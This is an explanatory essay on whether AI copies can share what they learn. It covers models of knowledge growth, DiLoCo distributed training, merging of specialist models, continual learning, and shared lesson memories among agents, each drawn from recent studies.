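The model suggests that lossless copying among AI systems removes a limit on the growth of knowledge but doesn't produce growth by itself. Once files rarely disappear, the pace of growth depends on how often new ideas turn up (*a*) and how many of them build on earlier ones (*b*). It also depends on selection, because an idea should only count towards K if it is worth keeping. If a thousand agents propose 1,000 changes and 100 of them are improvements, *a* is 100 only if somebody can tell which ones they are. The values of *a*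 and *b* would have to come from experiments with populations of AI agents. The threshold in the model doesn't settle the dispute over whether exact copying would make AI capability jump.

### What perfect copying leaves in place

The small model treats *a* and *b* as constant, which assumes that a population never runs out of useful things to discover. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, drop that assumption. In their model, one string of ones and zeros represents a society's technology and another represents its problems. Both strings pass to the next generation without copying errors. The society generates random changes to them, adopting some blindly and others only if they make the strings match better. Longer problems can bring in more resources, while technology that doesn't fit them uses resources up. A society that runs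 out of resources can no longer change either string.

About 98 percent of the runs ended in this way. That figure includes settings in which societies adopted changes almost blindly, and blindly adopting a deletion is a kind of loss. But even in the setting where societies most often survived, only 11.4 percent of them lasted the full 10,000 generations. Societies that were too strict often got stuck. When they adopted 99 percent of changes on merit, many never got beyond short strings, and the average length was only about 11 digits. Unlimited growth required strong selection of both technology and problems, and enough random change to keep the society from getting stuck. These percentages depend on the model's rules about resources, but they are a warning that accurate inheritance does not guarantee growth.

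The small model also assumes that knowledge stays true. A perfect copy of an outdated fact is still outdated, and Le gives a formula that covers both problems. Suppose a series of AI models each learn partly from fresh information and partly from the previous model. Let φ be the chance that the fresh information includes a given fact, σ the chance that copying preserves it, and *u* the chance that it changes between generations. The share of facts that the models get right settles at:

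φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − *u*))

If φ is 10 percent, copying is perfect, and no facts change, the models eventually get everything right. If copying loses 10 percent of facts per generation, the share they get right falls to 53 percent. The result is the same if copying is perfect but 10 percent of facts change each generation, except that the models then give confident wrong answers instead of having gaps in what they know.

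Le tested this with a small language model and 2,000 made-up people, each living in one of 50 cities. Each generation of the model trained on a mixture of fresh text giving current facts and text from the previous generation. In one group, each generation started from the previous generation's weights, and in the other, each started from the original weights. With 30 percent fresh text and nobody moving, the models that inherited weights gave the correct city for 65 percent of people, against 19 percent for those that started over. When 40 percent of people moved in each generation, inheriting weights was still better overall, but its advantage was much smaller. The models that inherited weights gave the correct city for 28 percent of people and an outdated one for 21 percent, compared with 12 and 8 percent for the others.

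In the growth equation, λ should therefore include both knowledge that disappears and knowledge that goes out of date. Exact copying prevents only the disappearance. If 2 percent of what a population knows becomes false or useless each year, and existing knowledge does not speed up discovery, K levels off at 50 years' worth of new discoveries even if every file lasts forever. Obsolescence hardly affects mathematical proofs but is a serious problem for notes about a company's accounts.

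Finally, the small model leaves out the effort of learning what others have discovered. In Montrey and Shultz's model, accurate copying is worthwhile whenever it takes less effort than the trial and error it replaces. Copying a computer file easily meets that condition, but using the file still takes effort. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes a model in which learning and innovation both take less effort as culture grows. Knowledge increases exponentially at first, but it still reaches an upper limit because learning always takes some effort.

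This limit mostly doesn't apply to copied weights, since the new copy doesn't have to study anything, but it does apply to written lessons. If each lesson takes up 50 tokens, 20,000 lessons would fill a context window of a million tokens and leave no room for the work itself. A group of agents that saved 100 lessons a day would reach that point in less than seven months. After that, each agent would have to pick out the lessons it needs, or developers would have to find a way to train the lessons into the weights.

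## Can copies that have learned different things be merged into one?

Written lessons take up limited room in the context window, so it would help if copies could pool what they have learned in their weights instead. Copies already do this during training, and they lose nothing if they do so after every small adjustment to the weights. Pooling gets harder the more each copy has learned by itself.

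### Averaging at every step

A single chip would take too long to process all the text that a large language model learns from. Developers therefore train many identical copies of the model on different text and average the copies' adjustments after every step. Engineers call this data-parallel training, and Hinton's estimate of a trillion bits refers to this exchange of adjustments.

Suppose a weight is 1.00. One copy computes from its text that the weight should rise by 0.04, and another computes from a different text that it should rise by 0.02. They average the two, and both raise the weight to 1.03. A single copy that had read both texts before changing anything would have made the same change, because the adjustment for a batch of text is the average of the adjustments for its parts. Apart from rounding, nothing is lost, however many copies take part. But the copies never come to know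 different things, so they are in effect one model that reads many texts at once.

Reading more at once has diminishing returns. If four times as many copies split a fixed amount of text, the model makes only a quarter as many adjustments. Charles, Teston and colleagues found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that basing each adjustment on two or four times as much text made the results of data-parallel training much worse. A thousand copies therefore don't learn a thousand times as fast as one. They also need very fast connections, and a single slow or broken machine can hold up all the others.

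### Synchronising less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets copies work alone for a while between exchanges. Each copy starts from the same shared weights and trains on its own text for, say, 30 steps. It then subtracts the shared weights from its own to find out how much it has changed, and the copies average these changes:

new shared weights = old shared weights + η × average of (copy's weights − old shared weights)

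If η (eta) is 1, the new shared weights are the average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo also carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum, which improves the results considerably. All copies then load the new shared weights and start another round.

The average is no longer exactly what one copy would have learned from all the text. After the first step, the copies have different weights, so each computes its next adjustment from a different starting point. An adjustment that improves one copy may not improve the average.

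The method comes from federated learning, in which the training data sits on many people's devices and privacy or slow connections prevent anyone from collecting it. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only its changes to the model to a server, which averages the changes from all the devices. If every device takes just one training step before sending, this is the same as data-parallel training, as Horoi, Thérien and colleagues point out in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026).

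Researchers judge these methods by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Charles and colleagues found that eight copies synchronising every 30 steps had a loss 3.9 percent higher than data-parallel training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1 percent higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights, the loss was 0.29 percent higher with four copies and 0.19 percent lower with two, with less than a hundredth of the communication. A single copy using DiLoCo's procedure did as well as two, so the improvement doesn't come from sharing. The occasional momentum step seems to help by itself. Compared with that single copy, splitting the work among four raised the loss by about 0.5 percent.

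Earlier studies stopped at about 16 to 20 copies. Horoi and colleagues went up to 128, using a small model with 178 million weights. They also tested IsoLoCo, their own variant of DiLoCo. The table compares the loss for both methods with 2.881, the loss for data-parallel training.

| Copies | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 (−0.4%) | 2.842 (−1.4%) |
| 8 | 2.950 (+2.4%) | 2.889 (+0.3%) |
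| 32 | 3.077 (+6.8%) | 2.992 (+3.9%) |
| 128 | 3.355 (+16.5%) | 3.160 (+9.7%) |

The result in the last row is worse than the percentages suggest. At a loss of 2.881, a model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. At a loss of 3.355, that number rises to 29. However, the total amount of text was the same in every run, so each of the 128 copies had only about 4,000 tokens to learn from per step. The experiment only tested dividing the same work among more copies, so we don't know how well they would do if each brought additional text.

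A few directions of change tend to dominate the average, and IsoLoCo does better because it evens out the strength of the directions. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the strongest. Synchronising less often did less damage than adding copies. With eight copies, synchronising every 240 steps instead of every 30 raised DiLoCo's loss by only 2 percent, even though the copies then synchronised fewer than 30 times in the whole run. Larger models seem to tolerate long intervals even better, according to Charles and colleagues.

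*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, looser version of the procedure, in which copies don't wait for one another. A central program collects changes from whichever copies are ready, and a copy that breaks down can rejoin later. Models with up to 9 billion weights, trained this way using eight copies, did as well on benchmarks as models trained with data-parallel training. Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Douillard, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 2026). In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for data-parallel training.

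One of their experiments suggests that averaging several copies into each update works better than absorbing them one at a time. The eight copies ran on chips of different speeds. When the central program updated the shared weights as soon as a single copy reported, the average score on vision benchmarks was 25.7 percent, compared with 37.6 percent when it waited for all eight. When it waited briefly so that more copies could join each update, the score was 37.0 percent.

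The copies' shared weights may not even need to match exactly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) keeps these weights only approximately the same across copies and gets results comparable to DiLoCo's. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI estimates that training over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI considers such training technically feasible for frontier models, but thinks its developers are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

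In the DiLoCo experiments, all the copies were trained to predict the next token, each on a share of the same collection of text, so their changes mostly agreed. Copies that worked separately for a hospital, a bank and a software company would have less in common.

### Adding task vectors

Merging in the usual sense starts from models that have already specialised. Someone takes a base model and trains one version of it on mathematics and another on medicine, for example, then combines the two without further training. The most common approach uses task vectors. A model's task vector is the list of differences between its weights and those of the base model, and merging adds these lists together:

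merged weights = base weights + λ × sum of (each model's weights − base weights)

λ is a scaling factor that the developer chooses. Horoi and colleagues point out that without momentum, each round of DiLoCo uses this formula, with λ equal to η divided by the number of copies. DiLoCo merges often and in small steps, while ordinary merging happens once, after a lot of separate training.

The table shows a made-up example with only two weights.

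| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Accounting specialist | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Chemistry specialist | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Sum of the changes | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Merged with λ = 0.5 (plain average) | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Merged with λ = 1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Training raised the first weight in the accounting specialist and lowered it in the chemistry specialist, so the changes nearly cancel out and the merged value isn't close to either specialist's. Researchers call this interference. Only the chemistry specialist's training changed the second weight, but plain averaging still halves that change. With ten specialists, it would leave only a tenth. A larger λ prevents this dilution but also amplifies every specialist's unhelpful changes.

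Several methods try to reduce interference. TIES discards each model's smallest changes, then, for each weight, averages only the changes in whichever direction, up or down, has the larger total. In the example, this gives 1.8 and 2.6. The merged model keeps the accounting specialist's only change in full, but it keeps the chemistry specialist's change to the second weight and not the first. DARE discards a random portion of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. These methods can work because many of the changes in a real model hardly matter. But when two specialists need different values for the same weight, no single value works for both.

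### Why the models need a common starting point

The formula pairs up weights by their position in the network, so it can't merge models of different designs, such as Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4. Even the same design isn't enough, because two networks that learned separately from scratch could do exactly the same job with their neurons in a different order. In one, neuron 1 might respond to dates and neuron 2 to sums of money, and in the other the reverse. Averaging their weights would produce two neurons that each respond weakly to both. This resembles Hinton's problem with brains, where the connection strengths in one person's brain would be no use in another's.

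Models that start from the same trained weights mostly keep the arrangement they began with. Researchers can check this by measuring the loss along a straight line from one model's weights to another's. If the loss stays low throughout, the average of the two models, which lies at the midpoint, should work too. Low loss along the whole line is called linear mode connectivity. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues explain in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) that it typically arises because the models share much of their training history.

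Merging works less well as the models diverge. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured how far the loss rises along the line between the weights of pairs of specialists. The rise grew steadily with longer training but was still moderate after five times as many steps as each specialist needed to reach its best loss. They trained only small adapters, which probably helped keep the specialists close to the base model.

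### How many specialists fit into one model?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, took base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and trained nine specialists from each: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. They merged many different subsets, 10,866 models in total, and measured the loss in all nine fields. For a merge of *k* specialists, the average loss closely followed a simple formula:

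loss = floor + *A* / (*k* + *b*)

The floor is the level that the loss approaches as more specialists are added. *A* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The formula implies that the first few specialists bring most of the benefit. In the experiments, going from one specialist to five gave 85 percent of the improvement seen in going from one to nine, and going to six gave 90 percent. Benchmark scores levelled off sooner, at about three specialists.

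The researchers also derived the formula mathematically. Each specialist's change has a part shared by all the specialists and a part of its own. Averaging preserves the shared part, while the individual parts cancel out more as *k* grows. The variation that remains shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*, and so does its contribution to the loss.

With nine specialists, the loss fell as the base model grew, from 0.739 for the smallest to 0.430 for one with 32 billion weights. Larger models predict text better anyway, so this is weak evidence about merging itself. But *A* also stayed about the same or shrank as the models grew, so the larger ones needed no more specialists to get close to their floor, and sometimes fewer.

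Results were much worse in *MIN-Merging* (Liang, 2025), which merged small image classifiers, each trained on a different task such as reading handwritten digits or recognising car brands. With plain averaging, a merger of two models retained an average of 79.7 percent of the specialists' scores. This fell to 62.7 percent with three models, 29.3 percent with five and 7.5 percent with ten. These averages are hard to compare because each added model also added a test, but the score on handwritten digits alone fell from 67.2 percent with two models to 10.5 percent with ten.

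These figures may not be reliable, because a different table in Liang's paper lists an accuracy of 74.8 percent for a model made by averaging ten such models. The specialists averaged 84.1 percent, so that merge would have retained about 89 percent of their performance, not 7.5 percent. The paper is therefore weak evidence for how steep the decline is. Its experiment with five language tasks and a model with half a billion weights is easier to interpret. The specialists averaged 82.7 percent on their own tasks, and a model trained on all five tasks together reached 79.1 percent. Merging the specialists gave 59.4 percent with plain averaging and 66.4 percent with task vectors.

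More specialists help in one set of experiments and hurt in the other because the experiments use different baselines. Wang and colleagues always tested on the same nine fields, so a "merge" of one specialist had to answer questions mostly from other specialists' fields, and adding those specialists helped. Liang compared the merged model with the right specialist for each task, which is much harder to match. A merged model can get better on average across nine fields while falling further behind the specialist in each.

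Some groups of specialists also had more in common than others. Those that Wang and colleagues trained all learned from worked solutions to problems, written by the same AI model. The image classifiers had to sort digits, satellite photographs and fruit into entirely different categories, so it makes sense that their changes would interfere more with one another, although none of these experiments varied only the similarity of the tasks.

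Liang's own method largely avoids the problem by keeping each specialist's changes as a separate adapter instead of combining them all in one set of weights. A small network called a router selects which adapters to apply to each input, and how strongly. With ten image classifiers, this method slightly outperformed the specialists. Without the router, average accuracy fell from 86.6 to 78.0 percent on five image tasks, and from 83.3 to 64.2 percent on the five language tasks. Each additional specialist takes up more memory, and the router has to identify which one suits each input.

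### Do better specialists make a better merge?

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues found that extra training can improve the specialists but harm the merged model. They trained specialists for seven language tasks, using from 2 to 2,048 steps. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2 to 81.9 percent, while the merged model's accuracy fell by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points with every merging method except plain averaging. Plain averaging didn't get worse, but it had the lowest accuracy at 256 steps. The decline also appeared in image models and in language models with up to 3 billion weights.

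The proposed explanation is that specialists learn early on what most examples have in common, and that later steps go mainly into memorising a few difficult examples, such as unusual or mislabelled ones. These late changes interfere with those of other specialists, so the merged model mostly gets the difficult examples wrong again but still handles the easy ones. This fits the mathematics of averaging, which preserves changes the specialists share and weakens those unique to one. It also suggests that merging models this way is a poor method for pooling rare observations.

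Kozodoi and colleagues got a different result with newer language models of 0.8 to 4 billion weights. They trained specialists in five areas for up to five times as long as it took to reach the best loss on held-out data. With plain averaging, the merged model had lost 14 to 23 percentage points by the end, but with TIES the extra training improved it by 2.5 to 8.7 points at the best length. They compare TIES to a random forest, which averages many decision trees that have each fitted their own data too closely. Overtrained specialists learn their fields well but also pick up a lot of noise, some of which TIES filters out before averaging.

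The two studies' results thus conflict on TIES, and also on plain averaging, at least where Horoi, Wolf and colleagues trained all the weights instead of adapters. This may be partly because "longer training" means different things in the two studies. In the 2025 experiments, the specialists were still getting more accurate on test questions at 2,048 steps, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues deliberately continued past each specialist's best point. They also used larger adapters and a different kind of language model. With so many differences, it isn't clear which of them reversed the result. The studies do establish that a specialist's own score is an unreliable guide to how well it will merge, and that the right amount of training depends on the merging method.

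Merging can also weaken behaviour that developers want to keep. Only one of the five specialists in the 2026 study had been trained to refuse harmful requests, so plain averaging reduced its weight changes to a fifth of their strength. After plain averaging, the model with 4 billion weights refused at most 25.5 percent of the harmful requests in a test. With TIES, the figure reached 68.5 percent.

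### From nine specialists to thousands of instances

Merging can combine skills that models acquired separately, without collecting their training data in one place. Wang and colleagues found that merging works nearly as well as training one model on all the data and takes a negligible fraction of the computation. Their formula still held when they extended one experiment to 16 fields. DiLoCo shows that many copies can train one model together, even over slow connections, as long as they synchronise regularly.

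Neither result shows that a company could send out thousands of instances, let each learn on the job and then merge what they learned into a single model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has imagined a central AI that reabsorbs its copies in this way. Liang believes that the router method could in theory handle thousands of models, but has not demonstrated it. A more basic obstacle is that instances normally work with fixed weights, so there is nothing to merge until someone trains each instance on its own experience.

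Suppose each of 1,000 instances learns one useful thing that no other instance knows. Plain averaging would shrink each instance's weight changes to a thousandth of their original strength. Adding the changes at full strength avoids this dilution, but if they are equally large and point in unrelated directions, their sum is about 32 times as long as any one of them (the square root of 1,000). That could take the model well outside the region around the base weights where merging works. TIES would not obviously help, because a change that only one instance needs could be outweighed by the other 999 instances' changes to the same weights.

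Averaging preserves what many instances have learned in common, such as a better way to use a popular program. But if they have all learned much the same thing, merging a few of them would be enough, as the early levelling-off in the merging experiments suggests. Averaging would lose something that only one instance had learned, such as that a particular company's date fields are unreliable. Developers can avoid conflicts between separately changed weights by training one model on all the instances' records, although the model may then forget some of what it knew before.

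## Can what one copy learns at work reach the others?

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so telling a chatbot that its answer was excellent doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

Researchers use "continual learning" to mean lasting learning from experience after deployment. People do this all the time, but AI companies have several reasons for not yet letting their models do it.

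### Why developers keep the weights fixed

One reason is forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts research from 1989 which found that when a neural network learns one task after another, later training can overwrite what it learned earlier. The cause is much like the interference that spoils merging. A single weight contributes to many skills, and training on new examples changes it to improve results on those examples. Unless old examples are mixed in, older skills get worse. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

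Developers can limit the damage by mixing old training data with the new, or by training only an adapter, though Transformer points out that adapters suit small updates better than large changes in skill. Mistral improved its Large 4 model with just three more weeks of training, so Transformer overstates when it says that updating a model requires retraining it on everything it already learned.

Experts disagree about how close a real solution is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sounded much less impressed by recent progress when he spoke to Transformer.

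Liu was talking about Nested Learning, a design Google published in November 2025, in which some parts of the network update their weights quickly while the model reads and others change more slowly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material, from text in their context. An ordinary model forgot Manchu once it was given Kalamang. The best version with fast-changing weights did nearly as well as a model that had only one language to learn. Liu said the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The largest model Google trained from scratch this way had 1.3 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 2,000 times as many.

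Even without forgetting, giving each instance its own weights would be expensive. Providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which they couldn't do if every user had a different set. A thousand full copies of Kimi K3 would take 1.56 petabytes. Adapters would need far less space, but the instances would still differ from one another, and combining what they had learned would raise the problems of merging again.

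Fixed weights are also safer. Transformer notes that malicious users could easily make a model racist if all feedback changed it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before a model's release may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning afterwards.

### How much does this hold AI back?

Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known argument that learning on the job matters a great deal. In June 2025 he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that large companies were failing to transform their work with AI because the models lacked abilities that human workers have, not because managers were too stodgy. Learning on the job was the first ability he listed.

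In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gave the example of a biologist at a dinner whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher there replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and every job involves a hundred small judgements like this one. Human workers just pick these up, he argued, but it wouldn't be worth building a program to train a model on each one.

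Others, including several quoted in Transformer, expect the problem to matter less or to go away soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from how humans learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the economy without continual learning.

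The two sides partly disagree about how much of what an instance learns on the job can be saved as text. Patel said that a model helping him with an essay comes to understand his style, then loses that understanding when the session ends. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to him, suggests that he collect good examples and put them into the context every time. That would probably work for a writing style, since the examples show what the writer couldn't explain, and it might even work for the slides. But somebody has to collect examples for each of those hundred judgements, and the examples have to fit into the context window.

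In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something within a year that they would call continual learning. He thought AI systems might take another 5 to 10 years to learn as well as people do.

### Long contexts and saved notes

Kimi K3's million-token window is similar in size to those of other large models. Early in 2026, Transformer reported that several models had windows of 1 to 2 million tokens. Google's former flagship, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could hold about 2 million, so the largest windows don't seem to have grown much since. An agent that reads and writes 100 tokens a second would fill a million-token window in under three hours.

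Context rot, the loss of accuracy as a context fills up, seems to affect some tasks more than others. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a model the entire history of its work for a user with giving it a small selection. The selection worked much better on a coding test where the history contained irrelevant material and instructions that later changed, but the full history worked better for personal services such as ordering deliveries.

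Summaries can drop the reasons behind decisions. Patel complained that Claude Code often reverses an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the explanation for it wasn't in the summary. The code survives compaction, but an agent that doesn't know why it was written that way may take it for a mistake. Saving the explanation in a file would probably fix this case.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get better with practice. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and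 some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with its memory and again with a fresh start on every question. They then calculated what share of the possible improvement the memory had brought:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Across six kinds of work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the highest gain, 25.4 percent, with its whole history left in the context. It gained 18.2 percent when it kept notes instead. A dedicated memory system called ACE cost the most to run and gained only 8.6 percent. Agents often stuck to wrong early conclusions even after feedback that their answers were incorrect, or relied too much on their latest experience. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the test shows that saving more notes, or organising them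 more elaborately, doesn't guarantee learning.

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, uses longer and more realistic jobs. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments that build on one another, and agents keep their memories and skill files while their weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, completed 47.7 percent of the assignments when given feedback and a second try. This understates how often it passed the assignments it reached, because an agent has to pass each one to get to the next. An agent with a steady 75 percent chance of passing would complete about 46 percent of the assignments and finish all five in 24 percent of tasks. Opus 5 finished all five in 23.3 percent. Its results are close to those of an agent that gets neither better nor worse, although the later assignments may have been harder, which could hide some improvement.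 A run without saved memories would help show how much it learned.

### How a shared memory works

Notes that an instance saves on a job can help whichever instance does that job next. A shared memory extends this to many agents, which can all read from and add to the same store of written experience. ShareMem, a system by Hu and colleagues, does this in five steps. Suppose many accountants each have their own agent, and one agent has just combined two lists of invoices.

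1. The software records the attempt, including what the agent saw, what it did and what happened. In one of the experiments, only attempts that earned full marks could go on to the next step.
2. A language model extracts a lesson. It reads the record together with up to five similar lessons that this agent already has, then adds a lesson, replaces or removes an old one, or leaves everything as it is. Its instructions are to take out details that apply only to this user. For example, "write dates with the day first" becomes "look up how the user wants dates written", while the accountant's actual preference stays in a private store.
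3. The system merges the lesson into the shared pool. A model compares each change with up to five similar lessons already there and again decides whether to add, replace, remove or do nothing. If ten agents learn the same thing, the pool should end up with one entry instead of ten.
4. When another agent begins a task, the system searches that agent's own lessons and the shared pool together. It gives priority to lessons from the same setting, such as the same website, and retrieves at most five in total.
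5. The agent applies the lessons, which it receives in its context along with up to ten of its own user's preferences. It can look up more of these preferences as it works, but not anyone else's.

*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) stores pieces of agents' attempts instead of extracting lessons from them. Each entry describes a situation (the task, the last five steps and what the agent sees now) and gives the next five steps that a successful agent took. An agent in a similar situation can follow or adapt those steps.

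*EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) arranges lessons in a tree, with lessons from single questions at the ends of the branches and more general rules nearer the trunk. The lessons can include parts of images, such as the relevant corner of a diagram. Two small models, each with about 2 billion weights, maintain the tree and decide what to retrieve.

*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a private memory for details about its surroundings and a shared memory for general procedures. For example, an agent keeps the location of a kettle in its private memory but can share the procedure of filling something before heating it. MemCo shares a procedure only if a cautious estimate of its success rate, which is lower when there is less evidence, is at least 0.35. A single success gives an estimate of 0.27, and two successes without a failure give 0.43. This rule keeps out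 procedures that worked once by luck, but it also keeps out real discoveries that only one attempt has confirmed. Averaging weights has a similar weakness because it dilutes whatever only one copy has learned.

In *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), small agents near the users upload their attempts to a larger model in the cloud, which selects the lessons to keep and sends advice back to all the agents. The larger model applies a stricter standard to attempts by weaker agents. With this system, weak agents completed some tasks on which a standard agent failed entirely, and they improved further when stronger agents joined.

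### What shared memories have achieved

The table gives one result, in percent, from each of the other four studies. Two compare sharing with agents that already learn from their own experience. The other two compare it with agents that have no memory, which makes sharing look better because an agent's own notes might have produced some of the same gain.

| Study | Test | Compared with | Without sharing | With sharing |
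|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Steps on websites, using Qwen 3.6-27B | Own lessons only | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated household tasks, averaged over 34 models | No memory | 47.1 | 55.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Eleven benchmarks with images, using Qwen3.8-27B | No memory | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| Liao and colleagues | Simulated household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, using Qwen3-32B | Own lessons only | 89.6 | 97.9 |

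Hu and colleagues tested four models on websites, personal services and coding. Sharing lessons between agents raised the main score in all twelve combinations of model and task type, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. Knowing the user's preferences helped far more. On the service tasks, Qwen succeeded 7 percent of the time with no memory, 27 percent with the user's preferences, and 29 percent when it also had lessons from its own work and from other agents.

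Sharing helped less when an agent had already seen more. The researchers varied agents' experience by changing how they divided practice runs on websites among 20 simulated users. Sharing added 4.1 points when an agent had no experience of the website in its test, 1.3 points when its own experience covered the website in about half of the cases, and practically nothing at 99 percent coverage. Sharing therefore seems most useful for new instances and unfamiliar jobs.

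Larger pools of lessons did not necessarily help. In one coding experiment, a version of ShareMem that could add lessons but not revise or remove them ended up with 462 lessons instead of 40 and scored 62.7 instead of 69.3. In two repetitions with different users, the add-only version scored 1.2 and 3.1 points lower. An agent retrieves only five lessons however large the pool is, so near-duplicates can displace more useful ones. However, the add-only version also wrote its lessons without looking at those already in the pool, so size may not be the only cause.

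Kim and colleagues found that a larger store did help. Success on the household tasks rose steadily as they increased the share of the store they used from 10 percent to 100 percent. On web tasks, it dipped when they used half the store and was highest when they used all of it. The two studies may not contradict each other, because Kim and colleagues' larger stores contained more attempts, whereas the larger pools in ShareMem mostly held more write-ups of the same experience.

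Choosing well among the stored attempts also helped. When Kim and colleagues trained a program to predict which piece would be most useful to an agent, success on the household tasks rose from 55 to 64 percent. On the web tasks, sharing raised success only from 18 to 20 percent, or about two more tasks out of 88. Agents benefited from attempts by weaker models as well as stronger ones. Three producers had supplied 98.6 percent of the household store, but almost a third of what agents retrieved came from the other 31, which suggests that a few unusual attempts can be worth more than many similar ones.

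Zeng and colleagues built each memory from 1,000 practice questions and tested it on 4,538 others, including some about documents, charts and diagrams. When each system used a memory built from its own work, its average score was 1.7 to 4.9 points higher than with no memory. The changes varied widely between benchmarks. For the system with the largest average gain, the score on one mathematics benchmark rose from 20.4 to 45.2, accounting for almost half of that gain. On one document benchmark, the score fell from 79.5 to 66.1.

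The researchers also tested whether different systems could use each other's memories. OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek Harness, two pieces of software that turn a model into an agent, both ran the same Qwen model. DeepSeek Harness gained 4.2 points from a memory that Codex had built and 3.0 from its own. Codex's memory also raised scores by 3.2 points when Codex ran a different model. With the stronger GPT-5.6-Luna, it raised scores on all four benchmarks tested, by 1.7 to 6 points.

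In another experiment, one system built a memory, the other added lessons from 1,000 new questions, and the first then used the extended memory. Codex scored an average of 2.1 points higher than with its original memory, and DeepSeek's system scored 3.2 points higher. Of these studies, this experiment comes closest to showing a ratchet, in which one system builds on another's improvements. But the extended memory drew on twice as many questions, so Codex might have gained just as much by answering the new questions itself. Codex's score on ParseBench, a test of reading documents, fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after DeepSeek's system changed its memory.

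Liao and colleagues reported the largest gains. With MemCo, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 83 percent of the household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, up from 46 percent alone. Agents with only their own lessons did well in familiar rooms but less well in new ones, where general procedures from other agents helped most. Choosing lessons to suit the situation mattered here too, and success in unfamiliar rooms fell by 16 points when the software instead always inserted five of the agent's own lessons and five shared ones. However, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse on planning puzzles with MemCo than with no memory.

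In most of these experiments, the researchers filled the memory in advance and froze it during the test. They measured what agents gain from an existing memory, not whether it keeps improving as thousands of agents use it for months. Many of the models were also small, and the best models may need less advice.

### Training the next model on the logs

Written lessons leave out whatever nobody managed to put into words. Developers can get some of this into the weights by training the next version of a model on logs of what many instances did. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it and deploys it. Every instance gets the new skills at once, and the skills take up no room in the context window. Evaluators can also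 test a model that will stay the same until the next update.

Sharing lessons by training new versions is slow. Suppose a company starts training a new version every two months and needs a month for training and testing. On average, a lesson waits one month for the next round to begin and another month for the new version to come out. That is soon enough for a better way to write code, but a warning about a temporary fault in a client's system will be out of date.

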